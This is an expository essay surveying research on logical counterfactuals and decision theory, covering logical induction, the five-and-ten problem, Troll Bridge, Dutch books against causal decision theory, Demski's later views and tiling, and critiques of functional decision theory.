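An agent might also learn from experience what its actions lead to. It would need to be uncertain about mathematics, including its own output, because it can't condition on an action to which it gives probability 0. In 2014 there was no good theory of such uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplied one, with a computable algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves these probabilities over time.

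The theory treats the probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process slowly lists theorems. Traders, which are efficiently computable betting strategies, buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader's potential winnings and losses are those it would have under any assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far allow. A trader exploits the market if its potential winnings grow without limit while its potential losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

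The older standard for probabilities is that nobody should be able to make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the reasoner a loss. That is too strict for mathematics, since a reasoner could meet it only by knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. A logical inductor may make mistakes, as long as no efficient trader can profit from them without limit. If the inductor kept pricing a recognizable series of theorems at 60 cents each, a trader could buy a share in every one and make 40 cents each time, so the prices have to approach $1. The inductor therefore learns patterns in mathematics, often long before it could check the individual cases.

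In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant uses such an inductor to make decisions in a repeated five-and-ten problem. In round n, the agent's action Aₙ is 5 or 10 and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent follows this rule:

```
if  E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10):  Aₙ = 5
otherwise:                             Aₙ = 10
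```

E is the inductor's conditional expectation on day n. Garrabrant shows that some logical inductors make the agent take the $5 forever, though one would hope it learns to take the $10.

The construction gives one trader most of the money in the market at the start. This trader buys conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if their condition turns out false. Its purchases push the expected utility of taking the $5 to about 0.5 and that of taking the $10 to about 0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are void, and it does the same in the next round. Traders who value the $10 correctly have too little money to move the price, and they never gain any because their bets are also void.

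The prices still meet the criterion, since nobody is making unlimited profits. Under this criterion, an opinion is corrected only when somebody loses money on it, and nobody loses money on an action that is never taken. Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable".

On whether a single rich and perverse trader is a fair test, Eisenstat replied that logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers have to look at worst cases, and he expected the problems they find this way to correspond to real ones in very capable systems. He also noted that this particular example could be fixed by having the inductor give probability 1 to whatever it has already proved and respect simple logical relations between sentences. It would then assign probability 1 to the statement that the $10 pays 1. But this fix doesn't help when the agent can't prove what its actions lead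 to and has to generalize from experience, and those are the problems researchers wanted logical inductors for.

### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below a small number ε, and otherwise compares expected utilities as before. This adapts the chicken rule to probabilities. Bets about the $10 are now sometimes settled, so the perverse trader loses its money and the agent learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

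One problem with exploration is that an agent that makes many decisions will eventually take a disastrous action, or an irreversible one such as switching itself off. As a comment on *What Would I Do?* points out, the agent can explore more and more rarely, so that the share of its actions that are exploratory approaches zero. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since a single irreversible action is enough.

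Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. An agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule fired, and other agents may be able to predict the first but not the second. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. At first both cooperate. When the agent sometimes defects to explore, the opponent can't foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent does well and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too, which leaves both worse off, but in the agent's data its choice still appears to have no effect on the opponent's.

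A small change to the utility in the five-and-ten problem shows the same thing with numbers. Let

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

where Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the inductor's own probability that the agent will take the $5. The agent earns a little more for taking the $10 and much more if the inductor expects it to take the $5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor exactly as well informed as the agent. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets about (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 per round, and one that reliably takes the $10 gets about 0.01.

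When the agent explores, the prediction has already been made without accounting for the exploration. For any fixed prediction, the $10 pays 0.005 more than the $5, so the agent learns to take the $10 and gives up about nine-tenths of what it could have had. Its data accurately show what happens when it takes the $5 unexpectedly, but it needed to know what would happen if it were an agent that takes the $5.

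This failure closely resembles CDT's failure in the original Newcomb's problem, even though nobody programmed the agent to reason causally. Exploration separates the agent's action from its usual causes, including the reasoning that a predictor would examine, much as Pearl's cut separates a node from its causes. Exploration therefore works well for learning physical effects but poorly for learning what depends on the agent's decision procedure. Garrabrant's other obstacle is that no one has a way to make a logical inductor logically updateless.

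### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge that a troll will blow up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying put 0. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs in PA and crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10. PA is consistent, so crossing is safe.

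C stands for "the agent crosses", and B stands for the sentence "C → U = −10", meaning "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The following argument works in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's code, it has found a proof in PA that crossing pays 10.
4. PA can check that this search succeeded and that the agent therefore crosses. So PA proves C.
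5. From C and B, PA proves that U = −10. From C and the proof in step 3, it proves that U = 10. So PA is inconsistent.
6. The agent has crossed and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, U = −10. This is B itself. So if PA proves B, then B is true.
8. PA has now proved □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent is thus certain that the bridge would blow up, and it stays where it is.

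The agent can defend not crossing, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, PA can't prove that it is, and the agent crosses only when it has a proof that crossing is safe. But its certainty looks wrong. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In effect, the agent reasons that it would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, that only an inconsistent reasoner can prove this, and that it should therefore not cross. Some readers find this argument sane, but the agent is judging an action by what it would reveal about the agent before considering what the action does. A chess player who reasoned this way might reject a good move because only a fool would play it, when the only evidence for that is the player's own habit of rejecting it.

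### Why the prior doesn't help

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better, because it can accept a small risk that its logic is unsound. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. To keep its conditional probabilities defined, it follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it gives probability 0. Otherwise it crosses or stays, whichever has the higher expected utility, and it stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

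Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, because it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Hence, if the logic proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent gives "if I cross, I get −10" probability 1, so its expected utility conditional on crossing is −10, and it stays.

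This argument doesn't use the agent's prior probabilities. Before it finds the proof, the agent may think there is one chance in a billion that the chicken rule will make it cross. The proof then makes the conditional certain, so there is no risk left to weigh. The size of the loss doesn't matter either. If the explosion reduced the agent's utility by only 0.000001, the agent would still turn down a nearly certain gain of 10 to avoid it. An agent can avoid the conclusion only by not updating fully on what it proves, or by using something other than conditional probability to evaluate its actions.

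Exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Exploring isn't a good reason to cross, so in this version the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Every crossing is then either deliberate or punished by the troll, and the earlier argument still works because a proof that crossing is bad would rule out the deliberate crossings. A logical inductor that explores may cross deliberately for a long time, receive 10 each time it does, and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the proof and stops crossing, even though the bridge hasn't changed.

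An ordinary learning agent that does no logical reasoning can also fail here, since the bridge blows up whenever it experiments. Whether it does depends on its prior. If it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses deliberately, does well and continues. An agent that updates fully on proofs won't cross once it has the proof, even with a favorable prior and a long record of safe crossings.

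The argument depends only partly on the details of the agent's code. An agent that crosses when the options are tied would escape the argument as given, but the argument works again if the troll also treats a tie as a bad reason to cross. The chicken rule is harder to give up, because the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem return without it or a substitute. But keeping the rule gives the agent a way of crossing that the troll can punish.

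### What was still unsolved in 2021

By 2021, nobody had a generally accepted solution to any of the following problems:

1. Defining what follows from an untaken action without inferring anything about the action's causes. Eisenstat's counterexample calls for a logical version of cutting a link in a causal graph.
2. Finding every place in a description of the world where the agent's algorithm, or something that partly depends on it, is at work.
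3. Deciding which other mathematical facts should change when one imagines a different output for the agent's algorithm, and which should stay fixed.
4. Correcting a learning agent's false beliefs about actions it never takes, without making it take them, and in a way that still gives the right answer when someone is predicting it.
5. Crossing Troll Bridge while updating to probability 1 on everything proved and to 0 on everything refuted, which is the strict standard that Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, sets for a solution. The same agent should also take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.
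6. Making an agent that is uncertain about mathematics logically updateless.
7. Showing that a general method exists. Soares and Fallenstein had said in 2015 that it wasn't clear whether one did, or even whether their questions about counterpossibles were meaningful.

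## What did the researchers closest to the problem come to believe?

All seven of those problems were still open in April 2021, when Demski wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he had regarded the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled" for about a year. He had come to think it was a mistake to search for one correct way to evaluate an untaken action. The remaining work was to find the conditions that any reasonable set of counterfactual beliefs must meet, and to do a good deal of mathematics.

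### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

The idea came from Sam Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for judging actions by counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities. Demski resisted it for a long time because he couldn't see how anyone would determine the true logical counterfactuals. He gradually realized that Eisenstat didn't think it was necessary to determine them.

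Demski compares the study of counterfactuals to probability theory. The axioms of probability require a person's beliefs to fit together, so that the probabilities of rain and of no rain tomorrow add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. If the theory's inventors had insisted on first finding the objectively correct belief for every situation, they might never have found the axioms. The subjective theory of counterfactuals likewise lets an agent hold a very wide range of opinions about what would follow from actions it doesn't take. The theorist's job is to find the few coherence conditions that separate rational opinions from irrational ones.

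This would remove some of the open problems instead of solving them. Nobody would have to say in general which mathematical facts change when one imagines a different output for an algorithm. Agents could start with different answers and learn from experience. But the coherence conditions would then have to be strong enough for experience to correct a bad starting answer, and most of Demski's difficulties come from this requirement.

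### The Dutch book against causal decision theory

Demski's main condition is that an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action should equal its conditional expectation, the one EDT uses. He supports this with a Dutch book argument, in which he uses "CDT" for any theory that ranks actions by counterfactuals, whether physical or logical.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) sets the first version in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay or run. A CDT agent does each with 50% probability. While choosing, it expects a 50% chance of survival, since its choice can't change Death's plans. The bookmaker makes two offers.

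1. Together with its choice of city, the agent may pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that pays 3 if it survives. By its causal expectations the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.
2. Right after the choice, before anything else happens, the bookmaker offers 0.5 in return for 3 if the agent survives. The agent now knows which city it chose and expects Death to be there. It sees no chance of having to pay the 3, so it accepts again.

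The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 0.5 whether it lives or dies. It can foresee this but still takes the first bet, because the bookmaker will make the second offer in any case.

A commenter doubted that this worked outside Death in Damascus, and tried it on an agent that slightly prefers a left path, worth 0, to a right path, worth −10. A cosmic ray hit subtracts another 1,000, and the agent hardly ever goes right unless a ray has hit it. Its causal expectation for going right is therefore about −10, and its conditional expectation is about −1,010. To exploit the gap, the bookmaker would have to get the agent to go right, for instance by selling it a bet for 1 that pays 12 if it goes right unharmed. But that bet makes going right the best option, so the agent would go right for that reason, and going right would no longer be a sign of a ray hit. Demski replied with bets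 too small to change which path the agent prefers, and in this repaired version the agent loses nine ten-millionths of a unit.

He later replaced the argument with a more general one, which is easiest to see in a small version of Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two. Its causal expectation for one-boxing is 0.5 × $10 = $5, because the choice can't affect what is in the big box. Its conditional expectation is $10, because the predictor is perfect.

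1. Just before the decision, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract for 2 cents. If the agent one-boxes, the contract pays whatever the boxes yield minus $5. If it two-boxes, the contract pays nothing. The agent bets by its ordinary probabilities, which make the contract worth 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50, so it buys.
2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers 1 cent to take the contract back. The agent now judges each option by its causal expectation. If it one-boxes, it expects $5 from the box, which makes the contract worth nothing. If it two-boxes, the contract is void. It sells either way.

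The agent has lost a cent and learned nothing between the two trades. The same scheme works for any counterfactual rule and any action, as long as the two expectations differ and the agent gives the action some probability.

Philosophers and computer scientists were working on similar ideas at the time. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who takes a box therefore finds the money a quarter of the time and loses 25 cents on average. But at least one box is full whatever she predicted, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory must give one of them at least a 50% chance of holding the $3. The causal expected value of that box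 is at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it.

The seller turns the average loss into a certain one by offering, the day before, to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows it will otherwise buy a box the next day and expects to lose 25 cents, so it pays, even though refusing both offers would cost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a seller who predicts the buyer with any accuracy above chance can make the scheme work by adjusting the prize, and that a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. A buyer can escape the original offer by tossing an unpredictable coin, but this doesn't help if the seller empties the boxes on seeing the toss. The agents in MIRI's problems are mostly deterministic programs with known source code, so a defender of CDT can't object that they are too hard to predict.

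### What the Dutch book leaves open

The most important limit on Demski's argument is that it covers only actions to which the agent assigns nonzero probability. If the agent is certain it won't take an action, the conditional expectation is undefined, and no contract on that action would be worth buying. The possible loss also shrinks as the action becomes less likely. Demski acknowledges this but replies that realistic agents rarely know for certain what they will do.

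That is a reasonable reply for decision theory in general, but a logical counterfactual concerns an output that the computation provably doesn't give. The argument constrains an agent's beliefs about that output only until the agent finds the proof. The five-and-ten agent, for example, is certain that it won't take the $10, so it could not be Dutch-booked for believing that the $10 pays nothing.

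Another commenter objected that it matters where the agent's uncertainty comes from. Suppose a mechanism forces the agent to take every action with a small probability, and the agent only decides which action gets the remaining probability. It can then buy the contract for the forced cases and sell it only when its preferred action goes through. It gives up nothing in those cases, and there is no sure loss. Demski answered that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including one with such a mechanism, and that an agent that followed the advice in all cases would still lose money.

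A more radical way out is to hold, as some philosophers do, that a deliberating agent should not treat its own acts as evidence of anything in the past. Schwarz mentions this view in *A dutch book against CDT?*, which comments on the last chapter of the book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. On this view, the agent would not take one-boxing as evidence of a full box, and the gap that the bookmaker exploits in Newcomb's problem would close. But while deliberating, the agent has to ignore a correlation that it would readily bet on at any other time.

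In 2019, Demski wasn't sure how much weight a Dutch book should carry, since agents that follow either CDT or EDT sometimes want to bind their later choices. According to Demski, Eisenstat had for some time favored a theory with very few constraints on counterfactuals but eventually accepted the Dutch book argument, and by 2021 the two mostly agreed.

### The permissive theory and a lesson it can't learn

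Demski calls the theory with few constraints permissive CDT. It adds to the agent's language a basic expression C(A|B), "if B were the case, A would be the case", with one firm rule:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

If the agent believes that crossing a bridge would yield a reward of 10 and then crosses, it must either receive 10 or give up the belief. It can therefore test a counterfactual by making the condition true. The theory has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it.

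Permissive CDT avoids the Troll Bridge problem because an agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 without having to believe C(−10|cross). But it also allows two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and Demski argues that an agent that starts out believing it should two-box may never learn otherwise, however often it plays.

His example in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is the $1 and $10 version from above, played repeatedly by an agent whose beliefs are the prices of a logical inductor. Different traders back two competing hypotheses. Let p be the market's probability that the agent will one-box this round. Under the causal hypothesis, one-boxing would pay 10p and two-boxing 1 + 10p. Under the logical hypothesis, one-boxing would pay 10 and two-boxing 1.

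When the market can predict the choice, the round teaches the agent nothing. If the agent is sure to two-box, p is 0 and both hypotheses give a payoff of 1 for two-boxing. They disagree only about the option it doesn't take. When p is 0.5, they disagree about both:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal hypothesis | 5 | 6 |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |
| What the agent receives if it makes this choice | 10 | 1 |

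The logical hypothesis is right about whichever option the agent takes, so its backers should make money and gain influence. Suppose the causal traders are richer and set the price for one-boxing at 5 and for two-boxing at 6, and the agent one-boxes to see what happens. It receives 10, and the price for one-boxing rises to 10. But the traders now also know that the agent one-boxed, so p is 1. Under the causal hypothesis, two-boxing would have paid 1 + 10 = 11, so the richer traders push the price for two-boxing up to 11.

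Suppose a logical trader buys one share in the payoff of one-boxing and sells one share in the payoff of two-boxing. If the agent one-boxes, the trader gains 5 on the first share and loses 5 on the second. If the agent two-boxes, the prices fall to 0 and 1, and the trader loses 5 on the first and gains 5 on the second. The trader predicted correctly both times but only broke even. Since nobody will ever observe what two-boxing would have paid in a round where the agent one-boxed, the price of the two-boxing share can stay at about 11 forever.

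With ordinary conditional bets, the seller would have refunded the bet on two-boxing as soon as the agent one-boxed, and the logical traders would have kept their winnings. That is why Demski wants counterfactual beliefs to behave more like conditional ones.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's stubbornness. The agent one-boxes only as an experiment, so it may coherently suspect that the predictor fills the box during experiments but would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski accepts that nothing can be learned in that case, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that favors the causal hypothesis in ordinary cases too.

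The causal hypothesis has also not been proven to survive. A commenter argued that the price of the untaken option might settle elsewhere, depending on how traders place their orders. Demski replied that he had tried and failed to show that the hypothesis would lose, but hadn't really tried to prove that it would persist. He thought it would be great news if the commenter was right.

### The restrictive theory and Troll Bridge

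Demski wanted a restrictive version of the theory, with enough extra conditions that the agent's counterfactual expectations approach its conditional ones as it learns. The conditions must not force the two to be equal at every moment, because conditional expectations respond to proofs, and an agent that uses them directly never crosses Troll Bridge.

To show that the two demands are compatible, he considers an agent whose counterfactual expectations happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. If the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10, as in the Troll Bridge argument, its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent then crosses because crossing looks best, which is a good reason, so the bridge holds and the agent gets 10. A proof that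 crossing is bad therefore no longer implies that crossing is bad, so Löb's theorem can't be used to produce such a proof. Without that proof, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10, which leaves no gap between the two expectations for a bookmaker to exploit.

The two expectations differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false. This is the most original part of Demski's position. It explains how one could accept the Dutch book argument and still keep counterfactuals, which seem superfluous if they must always agree with conditional probabilities.

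One could change the troll so that it blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide that way don't cross. No agent could cross safely, so not crossing would no longer look like a mistake.

A commenter raised a more troublesome version of the troll. The agent has to work out its counterfactuals somehow, and if it uses anything resembling logical inference, the troll can watch for inconsistency in that system instead of in Peano arithmetic. The original argument then applies to the new system. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. His theory only makes crossing permissible, and he said he had no proposal for rules under which refusing to cross would be irrational. The commenter thought this missed the point, because if we can't identify the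 faulty step in the Troll Bridge argument ourselves, we should expect an agent that learns to reason as well as we do to accept the argument too.

The agent with the convenient expectations proves only that the combination is possible. Demski hadn't found conditions that would lead an agent to it, and he considered two ways to look for them. He could add axioms to the permissive theory until the logical hypothesis could win in the repeated Newcomb's problem, or he could start from conditional bets and make them less sensitive to proofs. A bet on A given B ordinarily combines a bet on "A and B" with a hedge that returns the stake if B is false. Once someone proves that B rules out A, "A and B" is worthless and the price falls to zero, even if B never happens. Demski wanted an indivisible contract that traders settle only by what happens. If the agent never crosses, the traders get their money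 back, and if it crosses safely, those who trusted the proof lose.

This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, even where it doesn't divide by zero. Demski knew of no philosopher who had gone that far. The agent would also need a chicken rule again. However, it could now cross because its contracts favor crossing, and the troll couldn't blame the rule for every crossing. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat had tried to reconstruct such a contract for logical inductors but hadn't quickly succeeded. When Demski sketched one in the comments, he admitted that it sounded "like a huge hack".

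He also told a reader that he should have phrased his claim more modestly, since the problem was settled only if the mathematics worked out. Even then, the theory would cover Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, but not counterfactual mugging. Logical updatelessness and a theory of several interacting agents would still be missing. Later readers asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics, and nobody in the discussion said they had. One reader offered a theory meant to handle Troll Bridge, but it had no account of learning, which was the part Demski lacked.

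### Avoiding impossible worlds

Other researchers tried to do without contradictory worlds. Taylor (2020), in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, imagines a robot that learns that its source code is a program A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have taken action Y, the robot seems to need a contradictory world in which A returns Y. Taylor objects that nobody had given a good account of such worlds, and that nobody could, because reasoning about them eventually reveals the contradiction.

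On Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can usefully consider what follows if it does X and what follows if it does Y, and it needs nothing more to choose. Once it has done X and knows it, every conditional about Y is trivially true. Whether the choice was good then depends on how much the evaluator knows, so it is hard for one agent to evaluate another's decisions. Taylor also admits that the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem return, along with the chicken rule and Troll Bridge.

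She had held this view until shortly before she wrote, when she came to prefer her second alternative, policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, its programmers would have written some other program B instead of A, and the robot would have found B when it looked. That world is unlike ours but contains no contradiction. A proof that A returns X doesn't prevent us from imagining Y, because the robot in that world doesn't run A. One has to accept that what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on what it does later, contrary to the usual assumption that later actions can't affect earlier observations.

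Demski objected in the comments that the consistent worlds may be too strange to learn from. Suppose going left has always paid 10, going right pays 5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite all this experience. Such a version may be likely only in a very different world, perhaps one where going right pays 100, and the agent would then go right in the real world. He also made a rough calculation about imagined versions of the agent whose code makes an exception and goes right about once in every N turns. If one in ten of them lives in a world far richer than ours, copying one looks attractive by around N = 10, so the agent may never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time.

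Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger. If the code is a pure maximizer's, a logical counterfactual requires imagining that going right maximizes its utility. It is easier to believe that an agent that goes right isn't a pure maximizer. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his example.

Taylor conceded to another reader that nothing in her account determines which program B is. A third reader suggested a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation, a construction derived from Pearl's work. Taylor accepted this as one way to specify B. It keeps the imagined world close to the real one, which helps with Demski's worry. But she had already noted that inserting special cases into the code is the kind of "stupid" change that a troll might punish. Taylor regarded her proposal as unfinished, but argued that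 its imagined worlds, unlike impossible worlds, face no obstacle in principle.

A year earlier, Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, had proposed removing contradictions by erasing information. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts a million dollars in the big box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take only the big box, so asking what it should do no longer makes sense, strictly speaking. Leong has the agent reason as if it lacked some of its knowledge. If we erase the sight of the million, the remaining facts fit both an agent that would take only the big box and finds it full, and an agent that would take both boxes and finds the big one empty. Both possibilities are consistent, and the first agent ends up much richer.

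Demski understood ordinary "what if" sentences in much the same way. On his view, "If it had rained, we would not have come" describes what the speaker would have expected from their earlier beliefs, before they knew they had come. He didn't think this helped directly with the counterfactuals an agent needs to make decisions.

It is hard to say what to erase. If we erase too little, the contradiction remains, and if we erase too much, the agent forgets what its options lead to. This is very close to the old question of which facts should change along with the agent's output. In the discussion of Taylor's proposal, one commenter thought the designer of a system could make use of the freedom to choose what to edit. Leong argued in the same discussion that social convention at least partly determines which counterfactuals count as valid. Leong and Demski had both given up on a single correct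 answer, but Demski still wanted bets and experience to rule out most of the alternatives.

### Demski's turn to tiling

In 2021, Demski already had another test in mind, which was whether a property "tiles." A property tiles if an agent that has it, and that can modify itself or build a successor, will make sure that its modified self or successor has it too. If agents of a certain design would rewrite themselves into something else given the chance, that counts against the design. The permissive theory does badly on this test, because an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and knows that it will two-box has good reason to change itself first.

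Eisenstat had proved a tiling theorem for decision theories based on logical inductors, but under strong assumptions that exclude Newcomb-like problems and require the agent to get feedback on what its untaken actions would have led to. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that a human supervisor could give some of this feedback by correcting the expectations that look most wrong. He strongly suspected that the restrictive theory, which nobody had constructed, would tile even in Newcomb-like problems.

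After MIRI closed the team, tiling became his main subject. In his funding request on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, he describes it as the study of when one mind can trust another. The results might show when an AI system would preserve its own safety properties, when people could justifiably trust it, and when it would refrain from interfering with human decisions. He also still wanted to use tiling to rule out bad theories of rational choice. He wrote that other researchers who had worked on tiling had moved on, and that he knew of nobody except his students who was continuing it.

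UDT tiles easily if the agent can work out exactly what its successor will do, but then trusting the successor is trivial. People trust a chess program to win without being able to predict its moves, and Demski wants a theorem for trust of that kind. The agent in such a theorem must be uncertain about the results of computations, including its successor's, and this uncertainty has been very hard to combine with UDT. In the request, which he wrote for December 2024 and posted about six months later, he said he believed he was close to a solution, building on unpublished work with Martín Soto. He has dropped MIRI's older approach to tiling, which relied on formal proofs and ran into difficulties with Löb's theorem, because he now expects results about probabilities to be strong enough.

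In his request, Demski mentions many unpublished results and ideas beyond the two papers on trust and the recorded research meetings. He names slow progress as the biggest problem with this line of research. His detailed plan covers uncertainty about computations and about values, systems that serve several people, and agents that describe the world in different terms. He doesn't mention the restrictive theory of counterfactuals in the plan.

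## Had updateless and functional decision theory already settled the question?

Demski, Taylor and Leong all thought that something important was missing. Other people close to the subject thought that updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) had already solved the main problem and that only details remained. Both theories recommend one-boxing, cooperating with a copy and paying Omega. The dispute mixes three questions: whether these verdicts are right, whether anyone has defined the theory that is supposed to produce them, and whether an agent could compute what that theory recommends in a new case.

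### Is the gap only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares gave two reasons, besides their comparison with mathematicians, for calling the missing account of counterpossible reasoning a technical gap. The first is that an FDT agent needs to evaluate only a narrow class of impossible suppositions, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's function had a different output. The second is that people seem to do this fairly well, since they can often tell when someone is predicting them and take that into account.

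The comparison with mathematicians works as long as the reasoner is uncertain. Tests for prime numbers, which a commenter raised in a later dispute about FDT, are a good example. In one common test, a prime number passes every round, while a composite number passes a random round at most a quarter of the time. A number that passes ten rounds is very probably prime, because a composite would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. If the number is prime, "had it been composite, it would probably have failed" is a counterpossible, but it still makes sense because it rests on how composite numbers behave in general.

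An FDT agent must keep using such a supposition after the uncertainty is gone. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is nearly certain that it will one-box, so it believes the opaque box is probably full. It must still conclude that the box would probably be empty if it two-boxed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that to prove there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

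Mathematicians can therefore use conditional probability to reason about a statement being false before it is proved, but once it is proved, assuming it false implies every statement. FDT needs something other than either of these. The human examples support Yudkowsky and Soares better, but they show only that people have good answers in familiar cases, and those answers need not come from a single rule.

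A later version of the theory did pass peer review. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares presented FDT, and they too said it needed a more developed theory of these conditionals.

### Is FDT well defined?

Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent who takes a given action, which is possible, rather than suppose a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines running a different function. But the predictor modeled the function the agent actually runs. To keep the prediction in line with the action, the agent must imagine the predictor forecasting as if the actual function behaved like the imagined one, which is again a counterpossible.

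Schwarz also doubts that an agent's beliefs under such a supposition still obey the laws of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. It is then certain of the premises but not of what follows from them, which those laws forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a standard theorem supporting maximizing expected utility also applies to FDT, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

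*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) repeated this objection. Demski replied in the comments that logical inductors have many of the virtues of probabilities without assigning certainty to everything their beliefs imply, but that so far they have yielded only a conditional closer in spirit to evidential decision theory (EDT). His reply answers the charge of incoherence but does not define the counterfactual.

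MacAskill, also a philosopher, calls FDT a "promissory note" because its advice is indeterminate even in Newcomb's problem. In his example, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor checks only the agent's nationality. She doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the natural reading FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends two-boxing. Yet the case for one-boxing does not seem to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

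Demski is willing to let FDT two-box in some of these cases. He also thinks the correlation may be partly logical. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why the agent two-boxes. If the agent one-boxed, those 10% might one-box too, though they may be too few to change the prediction. He treats such cases as further requirements on a theory of logical counterfactuals. That is reasonable for a research program, but in doing so he concedes that the theory doesn't exist yet.

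MacAskill next objects that whether two things run the same algorithm depends only on how we interpret them. Suppose a foreign calculator displays a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. The two compute the same function if the foreign convention for minus signs is the opposite of ours, and different functions if the conventions match. If the standard for sameness is loose enough, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

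A commenter in 2026 proposed, as a practical test, that two programs are related in the relevant way if learning one's output helps to work out the other's. Suppose an agent's twin runs the same code in a language that swaps upper and lower case. The agent can prove that the translation never changes a program's behavior, and conclude that its twin will do whatever the agent does. The test handles the calculator example, because a change of notation doesn't block the inference. It doesn't resolve the case of a rough model of the agent, where nothing is provable and only a correlation remains.

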